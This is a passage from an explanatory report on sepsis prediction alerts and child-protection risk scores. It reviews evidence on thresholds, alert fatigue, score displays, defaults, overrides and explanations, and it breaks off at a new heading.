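These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of cases, positive predictive value was 13 to 26 percent for the new version and 7 to 14 percent for the old. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had recognized the sepsis, the new version's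 AUC fell much less than the old one's, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The model performed worse at the two academic centers that treat the most complex patients. Malcom describes a similar pattern for version 1 in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. That version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

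In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. The table gives the published results as approximate numbers per 1,000 encounters. Both studies included emergency patients who went home, so sepsis is rarer in them than in the 2021 study.

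| Health system | Threshold | Alerts | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 (60% sensitivity) | 190 | 25 | 165 | 16 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 (60% sensitivity) | 53 | 11 | 43 | 7 |
| Mass General Brigham | 9 (82% sensitivity) | 212 | 24 | 188 | 5 |
| Mass General Brigham | Higher (60% sensitivity) | 88 | 18 | 70 | 12 |

The last two rows show the tradeoff for real patients. The higher threshold produces nearly 120 fewer false alerts per 1,000 encounters but misses about 7 more cases, so it avoids roughly 18 false alerts for each extra case missed. A hospital that considers a missed case worse than 18 false alerts should prefer the lower threshold of 9, provided its staff can respond to 212 alerts per 1,000 encounters. If they can't, the calculation for the invented office applies, and the lower threshold may find fewer cases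 in practice.

Dutta and colleagues used a more general version of this comparison, called decision curve analysis. It multiplies the number of false alerts by *F* / *M*, the harm of a false alert relative to that of a missed case, and subtracts the result from the number of true alerts. The model helped only when false alerts were much less harmful than missed cases. Even at very high thresholds, at least half of its alerts were false.

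All of these results depend on how researchers define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 11.4 percent under the definition used to train the model and 5.9 percent under a public health definition, although the threshold may not have been the same for both. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a definition that counts only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis doesn't appear as a missed case. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable that early. This exclusion removed 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

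Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend nurse screening or team discussions to sort true alerts from false ones. Suppose a nurse reviews the 190 alerts in the Michigan row and dismisses 80 percent of the false ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the true ones. Doctors then receive about 55 alerts, of which two in five are correct. The nurse has to spend time on all 190 patients, and two or three more cases are missed. These percentages are only an illustration, and whether nurses can sort alerts this well would have to be tested.

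### Two explanations of alert fatigue

The harm from a false alert includes its effect on how staff treat later ones. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving many of them. Researchers commonly cite it to explain why clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of alerts in hospital and clinic software. Many of these overrides are justified, so the override rate alone doesn't measure fatigue.

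In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much to process and cannot pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians gradually stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Hospitals should cut useless alerts or reduce the workload if overload is the cause, but retiring old alerts or changing how they look might be enough if the cause is desensitization.

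The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year.

Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year accepted reminders about as often as others did. However, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate (for example, 14 percent instead of 20 percent). Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

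This favors uninformative alerts over excessive workload as the explanation, but there are several reasons for caution. Annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician is with a particular patient. Ancker and colleagues had too many alerts to check individually, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. A clinician who ignores a reminder may well see it again at the next visit, so low acceptance may cause some of the repeats. Clinicians who received more drug warnings also accepted more reminders, which a simple overload theory wouldn't predict. The researchers suspect that differences between patients explain this.

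Evidence on desensitization was limited. Only six new reminders ran long enough to track over time, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder. Late in the season, many patients had presumably had the vaccine elsewhere. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Desensitization may therefore occur with some alerts and not others.

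More recent work mostly supports the emphasis on relevance and volume. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, reports that hospital staff linked fatigue to poor timing, low relevance, time pressure and information overload. Some said that consistently useless alerts tired them less, because they had stopped relying on them. A review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and it compared them at only one point in time, so busier or more difficult wards could account for some of the difference.

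### Cutting repeated alerts

If repeat alerts are a large part of the problem, hospitals could remove them without changing the threshold. In one before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent. This is encouraging, but pharmacists still overrode most of the remaining alerts.

Sepsis alert systems commonly silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence with version 2 of the Epic model and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts. Positive predictive value stayed low because silencing removes repeat alerts without making the model more accurate.

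Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a possible drawback in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran version 2, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. When they judged it hour by hour, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

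With an eight-hour silence after each alert, the hourly AUC fell further, to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that counts as false, and the silence then covers the hours when a warning would be most useful. But the calculation doesn't account for what staff do after the early alert. A nurse who has put the patient on a watchlist may not need a second alert, but a nurse who dismissed the first one probably does. A hospital could reduce the risk of missing a useful warning by ending the silence early if the score rises sharply.

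### TREWS and prompt responses

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model, has a much better record than the first Epic model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians who used TREWS, reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals, or 67 per 1,000, with a sensitivity of 82 percent. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those they evaluated.

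Part of the improvement came from delaying alerts. In response to clinicians' feedback, the developers of one hospital's version made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting staff. Waiting removes false alarms but presumably also gives staff less warning. The 38 percent figure is also based on the clinicians' own judgment, so it is not directly comparable with the positive predictive values for Epic's model, which researchers calculated from a fixed definition of sepsis.

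In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom TREWS had raised an alert before antibiotics began. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.7 to 5.1 points. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a reduction of 4.5 points among patients whom the system also marked as high risk.

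The study compared prompt and slower responses to the same system, without assigning them at random. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly because the patient's sepsis is obvious and easy to treat, or because the ward has enough staff that day. Either would lower mortality even if the alert had no effect. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians responded fastest to the sickest patients. Adjustment accounts only for differences that the hospital recorded. Several authors disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

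Still, an alert may plausibly help only when someone acts on it soon, which matters for the choice of threshold. Clinicians entered an evaluation within three hours for 73 percent of TREWS alerts. Staff facing 181 alerts per 1,000 patients instead of 67 would probably evaluate a smaller share in that time. Adams and colleagues suggest that future systems could reduce the total burden by prioritizing alerts for certain patients.

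### Randomized evidence on sepsis alerts

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two randomized trials that avoid the problem of who responds promptly. One, in an emergency department, changed who received the alert by having the software automatically notify a pharmacist as well as show a sepsis flag in the patient's record. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The design can't separate the effect of notifying the pharmacist from the effect of the flag.

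The other trial included 574 patients with sepsis at a Thai hospital. A machine-learning alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent. The median time from triage to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, perhaps because the hospital was already treating most patients quickly.

A larger body of work points to lower mortality, but much of it is not randomized. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a meta-analysis, pooled 36 studies of automated sepsis alerts, six of them randomized trials, and estimated that alerts reduce the risk of death by 29 percent. It used the pooled result of the 30 non-randomized studies as its starting estimate, then updated it with the trials. The 29 percent estimate is therefore affected by any bias in those 30 studies, such as bias from hospitals improving sepsis care in other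 ways at the same time.

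## Displaying the score

Once a model has scored a case, the agency has to decide what appears on the reviewer's screen. The options can all come from the same estimate. The table shows them for a child with a 14 percent chance of removal from home, which corresponds to a score of 15 in the Colorado tool. The colour, label and action are illustrative.

| Form | On the screen | What the reviewer can't tell from it |
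|---|---|---|
| Band | 15 out of 20 | How likely removal is |
| Probability | 14 percent | Whether that is high for a reported child |
| Frequency | 14 in 100 similar children | Whether that is high for a reported child |
| Colour or label | Orange, or "medium" | How close the case is to the next category |
| Proposed action | "Investigate" | How strong the grounds are |

A band gives the child's rank. With 20 equal groups, a 15 means that about 70 percent of children scored lower. Rank is useful to an agency that can investigate only a fixed share of its reports. A reviewer needs a probability to weigh the harm of a missed case against that of a needless visit. Colours and labels are quick to read, but someone has to decide where each category starts. If the display proposes an action, the agency has already weighed the two kinds of error for the reviewer.

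### Evidence on formats

Readers may respond differently to the same risk when it is stated as a frequency rather than a probability. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor tested this with forensic clinicians in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000). The clinicians judged a psychiatric patient more dangerous when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act than when they read that such patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so. One explanation is that the frequency makes readers picture actual violent people. The experiment shows that wording can make clinicians more cautious, but it does not show which wording leads to better decisions.

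Courts often use labels to describe a defendant's risk. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk assessment in criminal justice, gives the example of a defendant labeled medium risk for reoffending, low risk for missing court and high risk for violence, with a recommended level of supervision. Developers use such labels to help practitioners interpret the result, but according to the paper, there is little evidence that they lead to better-informed decisions. A developer might apply "high risk" to every probability from 50 to 99 percent, so one defendant could have almost twice the risk of another with the same label.

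Numbers have drawbacks too. *Forks Over Knives* cites a study in which judges in the Eastern District of New York attached different probabilities to legal standards such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The paper suggests that more precise displays, such as percentile ranks or reoffending rates, might make judges' decisions less consistent. That is plausible, but judges who all see the word "high" could agree with one another and still all overestimate the risk.

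The form of the reviewer's answer may also matter. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed a crowdsourced experiment on algorithmic risk assessments. Participants who answered with a probability performed much better than those who gave a yes-or-no decision. Screeners must eventually make a yes-or-no decision, but an agency could ask them to write down a probability first. It is less clear whether this would help trained staff, since the participants were not professionals working through a caseload.

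### What a band or label conceals

In the Colorado tool, which scores reports from 1 to 20, each step between 1 and 15 adds about one percentage point to the risk of removal on average, while each step between 15 and 20 adds about seven. An investigator with time for one more visit might have to choose between two reports whose scores are five steps apart. If the scores are 15 and 20, the removal risks are 14 and 48 percent, a difference of 34 points. If the scores are 10 and 15, the difference is less than 14 points. A reviewer who relies on the score alone would treat the two choices as equally clear, because the steps on the scale look equal.

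The same score also corresponds to different levels of risk in different places. In Colorado, a score of 20 corresponds to a 48 percent chance of removal in the county that Grimon and Mills studied and a 35 percent chance in the tool used in Douglas County. For the second version of Allegheny's model, the figure was about 55 percent among reports that the county had investigated, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

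Labels can mislead even more. The first version of the Allegheny tool showed one of four labels along with the score. The developers' test on past reports gave these results:

| Label | Share of reports | Removal within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% |
| All reports | 100% | 9.7% |

A report labelled "high" was slightly less likely than the average report to end in a removal. This happened because the tool combined two models, one that predicted removal and one that predicted whether someone would report the child again after the county closed the first report. The county gave the mandatory label to the reports with the highest removal scores, then based the other three labels on whichever score was higher.

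The number on the screen combined the two models in the same way. In the county's example, an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, while a younger child scores 7 and 11. The screener would see a 15, although neither child's removal score is above 12. High scores for another report could come from custody disputes, in which relatives call repeatedly about the same issue. The county dropped the model that predicted another report in version 2, partly for this reason.

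### The Douglas County transcripts

Researchers usually see the decisions that follow a score, but rarely the discussion. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, in which teams of caseworkers screened 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly chosen which teams received the score, so only some of these discussions included one.

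Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, with a range of one to 40 minutes. That average is about twice as long as the two Allegheny supervisors took per decision, and it took up a whole team's time. Teams spent about three minutes on the family's earlier contacts with the authorities, four and a half on the new report and three on their first discussion of it.

Teams with access to the tool opened it after this first discussion. A dial on the left of the screen showed the score, and a chart in the middle compared the removal rate at that score with the rates at other scores. When the score agreed with the team's view, the workers noted this and moved on. The researchers found no case in which a team questioned a score that supported its decision.

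Workers found scores in the middle of the scale frustrating. One team that was unsure whether to investigate a complicated report saw a score of 8 and thought it matched their indecision. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middle scores useless. But every score below 9 in this tool meant a removal risk of less than 5 percent, so the 8 was fairly reassuring, at least about removal, and seemed neutral only because it was near the middle of the dial.

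The chart could have corrected this impression, but the workers discussed only the 1-to-20 score, not the removal rate. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that this was because the score was more prominent, or because the rates in the middle of the scale differed too little to seem meaningful. The workers in Grimon and Mills's trial knew that risk rises unevenly along the scale and seem to have relied on the score too, but their screen showed the probability only in a corner. The Douglas County chart was in the middle of the screen, so displaying the probability more centrally may not be enough if a large dial is next to it.

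Scores that contradicted the team's view got the most discussion, but mainly because workers looked for reasons to set them aside. One worker guessed that a score would be 8, learned that it was 15 and said they would stick with 8. Workers argued that the model gave too much weight to old events or to parents' drinking, or that it lacked information about the family's circumstances.

Some of these criticisms were right. The model could not use the new report, so an injury described there had no effect on the score. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the concerns in the family's history, which is reasonable if another visit would add little. But other explanations were wrong. A worker attributed one low score to a history that contained only a drink-driving charge, although the model did not use parents' criminal records. Workers who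 don't know a model's inputs can explain almost any score this way, including one that should have changed their minds.

Only two decisions changed after teams saw a high score, both towards more scrutiny. In one, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had screened out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation covering both reports.

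A regression found no association between the scores and the screening decisions (p = 0.72). Eiermann and colleagues treat this as confirmation that scores rarely led workers to reconsider, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial association. The coefficient was −0.02 for each point of the score, with a standard error of 0.04, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.06. At the upper end, the odds of investigation would be about three times as high for a report with a score of 20 as for one with a score of 1.

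A stronger association would not have proved that the score influenced decisions either, because workers who never saw it could have reacted to the same family history. And in the Colorado trial, the score seems to have improved decisions even though high-scoring children were barely more likely to be investigated. A better test of influence is to compare teams that had the score with teams that didn't, as the county's randomised trial did.

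The transcripts are better evidence, because they record what the workers said when they saw a score. But they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, when some workers admitted they had not read the training materials. The workers also knew researchers were recording them. With more experience, workers might learn to read the middle of the scale, or might stop looking at the score.

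### Allegheny County's displays and defaults

Allegheny County has gradually moved from showing a number towards proposing a decision. Its tool covers only reports that the county may close without an investigation, because state law requires it to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect. The first version, which ran until November 2018, made investigation the default for about a quarter of these reports. The county chose the threshold to capture as many reports as possible about families in which a child had died or nearly died, and the threshold captured 49 percent of them in the test data.

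Version 2 replaced the old labels with a horizontal bar running from green at 1 to red at 20. For some reports, the screen shows the name of a protocol instead of the bar. A supervisor who overrides the high-risk protocol's default must give a written reason. The county later added a similar default to screen out the lowest-risk reports. In 2019 it expected the high-risk protocol to cover 24 percent of reports and the low-risk protocol to cover 4 percent. For the remaining 72 percent, the screen showed the score without a recommendation.

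The rules have since changed, according to a review published in 2024 by Allegheny County Department of Human Services:

| Protocol | Rule in 2019 | Rule in 2024 | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Score of 18–20 and a child aged 16 or under | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 | Investigate |
| Low-risk | Score of 1–10 and all children 12 or older | Score of 1–12 and all children 7 or older | Close |

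Before the low-risk rule changed, a report about an eight-year-old with a score of 12 came with no recommendation, but the software now recommends closing it. This required no change in the model's accuracy. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool, examines how design choices like this can function as policy decisions.

### How often supervisors override

Figures for the county's overrides differ. A study cited in the 2024 review found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins in the tool's early period. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a concurrence rate of 61 percent from December 2016 to November 2018, which implies that staff departed from the default in 39 percent of cases. The two figures may cover different periods or count decisions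 differently. The 2024 review says only that supervisors override the defaults "regularly".

Both figures are high for a default that the county called mandatory. Before the tool existed, staff had screened out 25 percent of the reports that version 1 would have marked for mandatory investigation. This suggests that the default did little to increase investigations of these reports, although the county had been investigating a shrinking share of all reports before the launch, and that share might have fallen further without the default.

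The second version seems to have had a clearer effect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that the chance of an investigation rose substantially for children under the high-risk protocol. Meanwhile, the share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. The default may have sent investigators to more families who didn't need help. But acceptance also fell after investigations of severe allegations, which the tool doesn't score, so other policy changes probably explain part of the drop.

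### The case for and against defaults

A default saves reviewers from turning a number into a decision, which is where the Douglas County teams got stuck. It also lets the agency weigh missed cases against needless visits once, instead of leaving each supervisor to do so under time pressure. Because supervisors must explain their overrides in writing, the agency can later check whether the reasons were good.

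The written explanation also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. At six minutes per decision, a supervisor who is unsure has an incentive to accept the default to save time, regardless of the family's circumstances. Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. When a protocol applies, screeners also see its name instead of the score, so they can't tell an 18 from a 20, even though risk rises most steeply near the top of the scale in tools like Colorado's.

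The freedom to override a risk score may be a weak safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes Allegheny County's assurance that supervisors have "full discretion" over screening decisions and that the tool does not dictate them. The company behind COMPAS, a risk assessment used in criminal justice, similarly encourages staff to override its scores when appropriate. How much protection such assurances give depends on whether reviewers have the time and information to notice a wrong default. There is some evidence that reviewers can notice errors, since Allegheny's screeners did not simply follow scores that a software fault had miscalculated.

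A default to investigate seems easier to justify than a default to close. If the software wrongly proposes an investigation, the family goes through an intrusive visit, but an investigator who has never seen the score will look at the case afresh. If the software wrongly proposes closing the case and the supervisor agrees, the case gets no such fresh look.

Low-risk flags are not always right, either. In the test of version 2 on investigated reports, 7.6 percent of those that met the original low-risk rule ended in a removal within two years. These removals made up only 1.5 percent of all reports that ended in a removal, so the rule would miss few cases. But the low-risk protocol now covers younger children and higher scores. The county would need to repeat the test under the current rule to know how many removals it misses.

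### Middle scores

Allegheny's display withholds the number for many of the highest and lowest scores and shows it for every score between 13 and 17. The Douglas County workers paid attention to extreme scores and had little use for middle ones, so they wanted nearly the opposite. One solution is to show the probability instead of the band, along with the agency's cut-off. If the cut-off were 5 percent, a Douglas County score of 8 would fall below it and a 12 presumably above it, even though workers found both scores uninformative.

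A visible cut-off would have some of the disadvantages of a default, since workers may treat it as an instruction. It is also based on the assumption that the chance of removal is a good measure of the harm a visit could prevent. An agency that doubts this could state on the screen that a middle score supports neither decision and that workers should decide based on the allegation.

The teams Grimon and Mills studied used more words about time and change when a middling or high score was available, so the score may help a team even when it doesn't point to a decision. Hiding middle scores would save a little reading time, but a reasonable compromise might be to keep them available without requiring anyone to discuss them.

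### Several children in one household

Showing the highest score in the household makes sense when the decision is whether to visit, because one visit covers all the children. But it makes larger families more likely to be shown a high score. If siblings' scores were unrelated, an Allegheny report with two children would have a 28 percent chance of including at least one score of 18 or higher, and a report with four children would have a 48 percent chance. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the true effect is smaller, but not zero.

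The highest score can also belong to a child whom the caller didn't mention. Under Allegheny's high-risk rule, the child with the high score need not be the child under 16. A 17-year-old with a score of 18 and a ten-year-old with a score of 4 would together trigger the default to investigate. The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial listed every child's score and emphasised the highest, which lets a reviewer see whose history is behind it. The list takes little space, and a screener who has heard an allegation about the ten-year-old would probably want to know that the high score is the 17-year-old's.

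### Missing scores

Reviewers also need to know why a score is missing. When Allegheny launched its tool, the software calculated a score only if at least one child in the report already had a county record. Newborns often had none, even when their parents had long histories with the county, so some of the children at greatest risk received no score. The county dropped the rule after about four months and began scoring any report in which it could match at least one person, child or adult.

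In Douglas County, reports that arrived after 5 pm never received a score because the tool ran only once a day, at the close of business. Teams sometimes guessed what the score would have been. A guess adds nothing to what the team already knows about the family, but workers might still treat it as support for their decision. Running the model again in the morning would be better than redesigning the screen.

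A reviewer may not notice that a family has few records, because the model may still produce a score. In version 2 of Allegheny's model, variables are set to zero when their data are missing, although the model often includes a separate variable to flag this. A family that moved to the county last month could therefore look much like one that has lived there for years without trouble. A line under the score showing how many earlier records the model found, and how far back they go, would help a reviewer tell the two apart.

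## Giving reasons and choosing when the score is seen

A reviewer who sees a high score usually wants to know where it came from. Without an explanation, workers tend to come up with their own, and in Douglas County some of these were wrong. An agency can display reasons with the score and choose when the score appears. Reviewers who have already reached a view may treat the score differently from those who see it before forming one.

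In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to select applications that might be wrong or fraudulent, and officials reviewed the high-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that nobody told these officials why an application had scored high. An official who isn't told has to search the whole application without knowing what kind of problem to look for. Amnesty also reported that the model used nationality as a risk factor, which officials could at least have objected to if they had seen it on the screen.

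### What a tool can show

The table gives examples for an invented child protection report. The reading costs are rough judgements.

| Kind of reason | Example | Cost to read | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Three earlier reports; father's jail record | Seconds | Whether each fact is correct and still relevant |
| Factor weights | Earlier reports +1.2; jail record +0.8 | Longer, and the scale needs explaining | Whether one doubtful fact accounts for much of the score |
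| Similar past cases | 5 of 20 similar children entered care | Minutes, if the reviewer opens the cases | Whether the cases are really alike |
| What the model does not know | No data on today's allegation or on services in other counties | Seconds | Whether the missing information matters here |

A reviewer who can see the model's weights can work out how much one doubtful fact matters. Suppose the model's sum for an otherwise typical child is −3, a probability of about 5 percent. Three earlier reports add 1.2 and the father's jail record adds 0.8, which raises the sum to −1 and the probability to 27 percent. A worker who knows that the father has no contact with the child might subtract the 0.8, which would lower the sum to −1.8 and the probability to 14 percent.

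Weights are also easy to misread. The jail record adds 13 percentage points if the reviewer counts it after the earlier reports (from 14 to 27 percent), but only 5 points if counted before them (from 5 to 10 percent). A display that gives each factor a single number of points hides this difference. And when two variables carry nearly the same information, LASSO may keep one and drop the other, so a fact missing from the list may still be a good predictor.

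Giving reasons for a score could in principle reduce double counting. A worker who sees that a high score comes mainly from three reports they have just read can tell that the score adds little new information. The radiologists described earlier still counted the same evidence twice when they had general information about a model's inputs. A list of factors for each case might work better, but that is a guess.

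### What child protection workers asked for

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, interviewed 12 screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County on ten ideas for changing the county's tool. They presented most of the ideas as sketches of a new screen. The workers had little formal information about the model, and some had been experimenting with it to see how the score changed. Not everyone saw every idea, so the counts for each idea are small.

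| Idea | Workers who found it at least somewhat helpful |
|---|---|
| Letting workers change which people and facts the score uses | 8 of 8 |
| Listing factors that the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| Listing factors that the model did and did not use | 6 of 8 |
| Showing similar past cases and their outcomes | 6 of 9 |
| Giving workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The workers mostly wanted details they could connect to the case. One screener saw a sketch that listed a mother's fourth referral as a factor and wanted to know what was in the report. All four referrals could concern the same incident, or come from people who keep reporting each other in retaliation. A supervisor wanted to know how heavily the model weighed income and public assistance. Another screener asked only for unusual factors, because workers have already read the usual ones by the time they run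 the tool.

Some workers also wanted reasons they could use after the decision. A supervisor said that seeing an irrelevant factor behind a high score would help justify an override.

The most popular idea was to let workers remove people or facts from the calculation, such as a dead relative or a father's jail stay ten years ago. Some wanted the supervisor to see both the original and the adjusted score, and one suggested requiring a written explanation of each change.

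If a worker deletes the father's record, however, the model returns the score of a similar child whose father has no record. That score may misstate the risk for a child whose father went to jail and has since changed his life. A worker could also delete facts until the score matched a decision they had already made, although the original score and the written explanation would make this easier to spot.

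Workers disagreed about whether seeing similar past cases would help. Some thought it would make decisions more consistent and easier to defend. One supervisor rejected the comparison because a neighbour's case "doesn't relate to what's going on at your house". A screener worried that people would assume similar cases always end the same way, which would entrench old biases.

Workers were more receptive to having uncertainty explained in a note about what was unusual or missing in a case than shown as a curve of possible scores. Some said the curve would confuse them or that they would just read off its peak. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural health problems who received services in another county. The tool had no data on those services and produced a low score, but the agency had to screen the report in anyway. A note about the missing records would have been useful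 there. A supervisor pointed out that such a note doesn't help when it repeats something obvious from the report, such as the lack of a named perpetrator.

Listing the factors behind a score cannot resolve some disagreements with it. All five workers the researchers asked agreed that the tool predicts a different kind of risk from the one they assess. Two of them said they think about a child's safety over the coming days or months, while the model predicts removal within two years.

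Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) heard similar complaints in 26 interviews at two other county agencies, reported in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as an additional source of information, but practitioners said it was hard to understand and often did not match the report's content.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what confuses workers but weaker evidence of what would improve decisions, because the workers reacted to sketches and did not use them on real cases.

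### Showing how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either these two facts or all eight facts on the screen.

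One test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the formula did not include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Participants who saw the formula had the information to notice this, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they corrected the prediction less than participants who saw only the result (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, produced the same pattern.

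On ordinary apartments, the model's help made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. Showing them a simple formula did not make them follow the predictions more closely. People who saw the full eight-factor formula did worst, though this finding comes from an unplanned analysis.

The researchers suspected information overload, since participants busy reading the formula might miss the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, 800 people estimated prices with or without a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, those who saw the formula did worse again than those who didn't. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant, and people generally corrected the model's errors more.

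This fits the overload explanation but does not prove it. The formula may instead have made the high price seem justified, because each bathroom visibly added $350,000. A warning that the apartment was unusual would help in that case too. The evidence that the warning helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for overload. The researchers also knew in advance which apartments needed a warning. An agency would need an automatic way to detect unusual cases, and its warnings would sometimes be wrong.

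The participants were members of the public, and a screener may be better at noticing an odd report than they were at noticing an odd apartment. Still, the results are a reason not to show every model weight on the main screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the model's workings until the user asks for them, which seems sensible for a model with as many variables as Allegheny's.

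### Reasons that make checking cheap

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that explanations don't appear to reduce over-reliance in other experiments either, and that in some studies they may have increased it. One possible reason is that checking an explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. For example, if a model answers a question about a passage and adds a written argument, a careful reader has to read both the passage and the argument.

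*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit from four options, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80 percent of the time. Half saw only the suggested exit. The other half also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

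In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not notably change how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance. A maze of that size is slow to solve alone, but checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is fairly quick. Later experiments found a larger reduction when the explanation was easier to use. A highlighted path, for example, is easier to check than a written list of turns. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

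These results show that reasons can help, but the reasons for a risk score rarely prove it wrong in the way that a path through a wall proves a maze suggestion wrong. A family can have three earlier reports whether or not the child later comes to harm, so a screener can verify the reports in a minute and still not know whether 27 percent is the right probability.

A screener can easily check whether the facts behind a score are correct and relevant to the child. If the screen showed that a high score came mainly from the record of a father who is in jail, a worker who knew the family could see the problem at once. Allowing such checks is probably the best use of reasons in child protection, and it would work better if each factor linked to the record behind it, with a name and a date. The screener who wanted to know what was behind the mother's fourth referral was asking for much the same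 thing.

### Score first or own judgement first

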